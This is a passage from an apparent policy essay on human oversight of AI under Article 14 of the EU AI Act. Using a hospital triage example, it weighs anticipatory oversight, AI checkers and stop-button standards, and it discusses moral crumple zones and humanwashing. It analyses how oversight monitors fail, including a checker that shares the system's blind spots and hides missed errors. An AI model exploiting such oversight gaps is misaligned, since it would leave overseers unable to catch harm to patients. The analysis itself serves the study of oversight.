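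They answer the first problem by saying that anticipatory oversight supplements real-time oversight rather than replacing it. The nurse still takes over when one of the agenda's conditions applies, so she needs to understand those cases but not the other several hundred steps. This is convincing as long as the conditions catch the serious errors, but a condition based on the agent's own confidence may miss them. The hospital could also have her examine a random tenth of the rankings. If the system misjudged 14 patients a day, she would see about 42 of the errors in a month. That might be enough to reveal a pattern, but it would leave most of the affected patients unprotected.

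Baum and colleagues also want the person who sets the agenda to be answerable for harm within her responsibilities, even if she did nothing wrong. Being answerable means that the people affected can demand an explanation from her, not that she necessarily deserves blame, since she may be able to justify what happened or show that she could not reasonably have known better. She has this duty because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

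The framework covers one person supervising one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it applies to several people sharing oversight, or to an institution acting as supervisor. A hospital usually involves both, so it is still unclear how well anticipatory oversight would work in the settings where Article 14 matters most.

### Letting other AI systems explain or check the output

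An overseer who cannot check a system's outputs might use another AI system to explain them or look for mistakes. Gaube and colleagues' definition of human oversight allows such help, and their examples include software that flags possible misdiagnoses. Article 14 also mentions "interpretation tools and methods" that help people understand an output.

Suppose a triage system is right about 980 of 1,000 patients, and a checker flags 18 of its 20 errors along with 49 of its correct answers. The nurse then has 67 rankings to examine instead of 1,000, and the system is right about only 73 per cent of them. Her overrides improve the results if she is at least 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Without the checker, she would have to be at least 49 times as likely. A nurse who is much less accurate than the system overall could still be useful.

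However, she now needs grounds to trust the checker. If it has the same weaknesses as the triage system, it might flag only 6 of the 20 errors. Her screen would show 55 flags instead of 67, and she couldn't tell from it that the checker had missed 14 errors. She, or someone who answers to her, has to know how the checker performed on errors people had already identified, and whether it tends to fail in the same cases as the system.

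The help can also make her less independent. Baum and Laux distinguish people who think alongside a system from those who think through it, and ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement by other means. Their clearest example of thinking through a system is a surgeon whose display shows boundaries between tissues that she could not otherwise see. A nurse who knows an agent's several hundred steps only from another model's summary is in a similar position. She can disagree with the summary only if she has access to something else, such as the original records or the patient.

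### Asking only for known limits and a way to stop

The least demanding proposal would interpret the law as requiring only that overseers know a system's limits and can stop it. It extends the weaker reading of Article 14, under which an overseer must know when to distrust a system but need not be able to tell whether a particular output is right. Organisations have reason to like this proposal because compliance is cheap. A better reason to support it is that a nurse can meet the requirement even when the system is much better at triage than she is.

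The AI Act's wording makes it hard to go this far. Article 14 expressly requires the provider to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, so interpreting it cannot be optional. For weapons, the law of armed conflict requires attackers to anticipate the harm to civilians, which a stop button does not help them do.

A stop control is also of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Gaube and colleagues point out that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have the means to act on it. They warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

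#### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish's term for what such a person can become is *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

The nurse could easily end up in this position. The AI Act places no duties on her, but her employer could still discipline her after a patient dies, and her written authority to change the ranking would count against her. The provider could point to its instructions and the hospital to her training certificate. Green similarly criticizes government policies on human oversight, which he says let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms cause. The blame can then fall on frontline staff.

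On Baum and colleagues' account, someone other than the nurse would often be answerable. Answerability depends on who had the chance to take precautions, and the manager who decided how many patients one nurse should watch had a much better chance than she did. The provider would also be answerable if its system failed to follow reasonable rules. Baum and colleagues stress that one party's responsibility does not reduce another's, so the hospital could not escape its share by blaming the provider or the nurse.

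#### Humanwashing

An organisation can benefit from an overseer who makes no difference, even if nobody is harmed. Wilson and colleagues use the term *humanwashing* for language that presents an AI system in the best possible light by mentioning human involvement. They compare it to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is.

They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop". Early research on remotely operated machines described a real loop, in which sensors sent information to a person and the person sent instructions back. Decision systems usually have no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping people in the loop only means keeping them informed, often without expecting them to act. A company can therefore use the phrase for someone who can stop a decision or for someone who is only told about it.

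The law can encourage such claims. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that a human played a role in theirs. They recommend asking for evidence of the person's effect, and also asking whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions. They consider the claim likely to be humanwashing if the person takes part in decisions but has no evident effect.

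#### When the minimum is enough

Supporters of the modest standard can reply that it needn't be nominal if organisations describe it honestly. In the earlier example, a nurse who set aside the ranking for all small children dealt with 5 of the system's 14 serious errors a day, provided that a doctor could see the children. The hospital could report this and state that she does not check the other rankings. Patients and regulators would then know that the other nine errors need another safeguard.

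This reply works if the overseer's knowledge is specific. If a nurse has learned only that "the system may make mistakes", even with a stop button she can only accept everything or switch everything off. The objection is then right, and her presence mainly protects the organisations that put her there.

### What each proposal keeps

The table treats each proposal as if a lawmaker adopted it alone. "Kept" means the person at the point of decision still needs the understanding, and "moved" means the work passes to other people or to another system.

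| Proposal | Knowledge of limits | Anticipation of effects | Reading an output | Checking an output | Knowledge of workings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid use without understanding | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept where the rule demands it | Not required |
| Confine the system | Reduced to limits that matter inside the boundary | Kept, as a worst case | Reduced to actions that need approval | Reduced to actions that need approval | Moved to engineers, as far as the boundary depends on it |
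| Move understanding earlier and spread it | Moved to testers, auditors and those who write the rules | Moved to those who write the rules | Reduced to cases handed to a person | Reduced to cases handed to a person; reviewers check past outputs | Moved to specialists, where anyone needs it |
| Let other AI systems explain or check | Kept, and extended to the checker's limits | Kept | Kept, with the AI's help | Moved to the checker, except for flagged outputs | Not required |
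| Ask only for known limits and a way to stop | Kept | Reduced to the effects of stopping | Given up | Given up | Given up |
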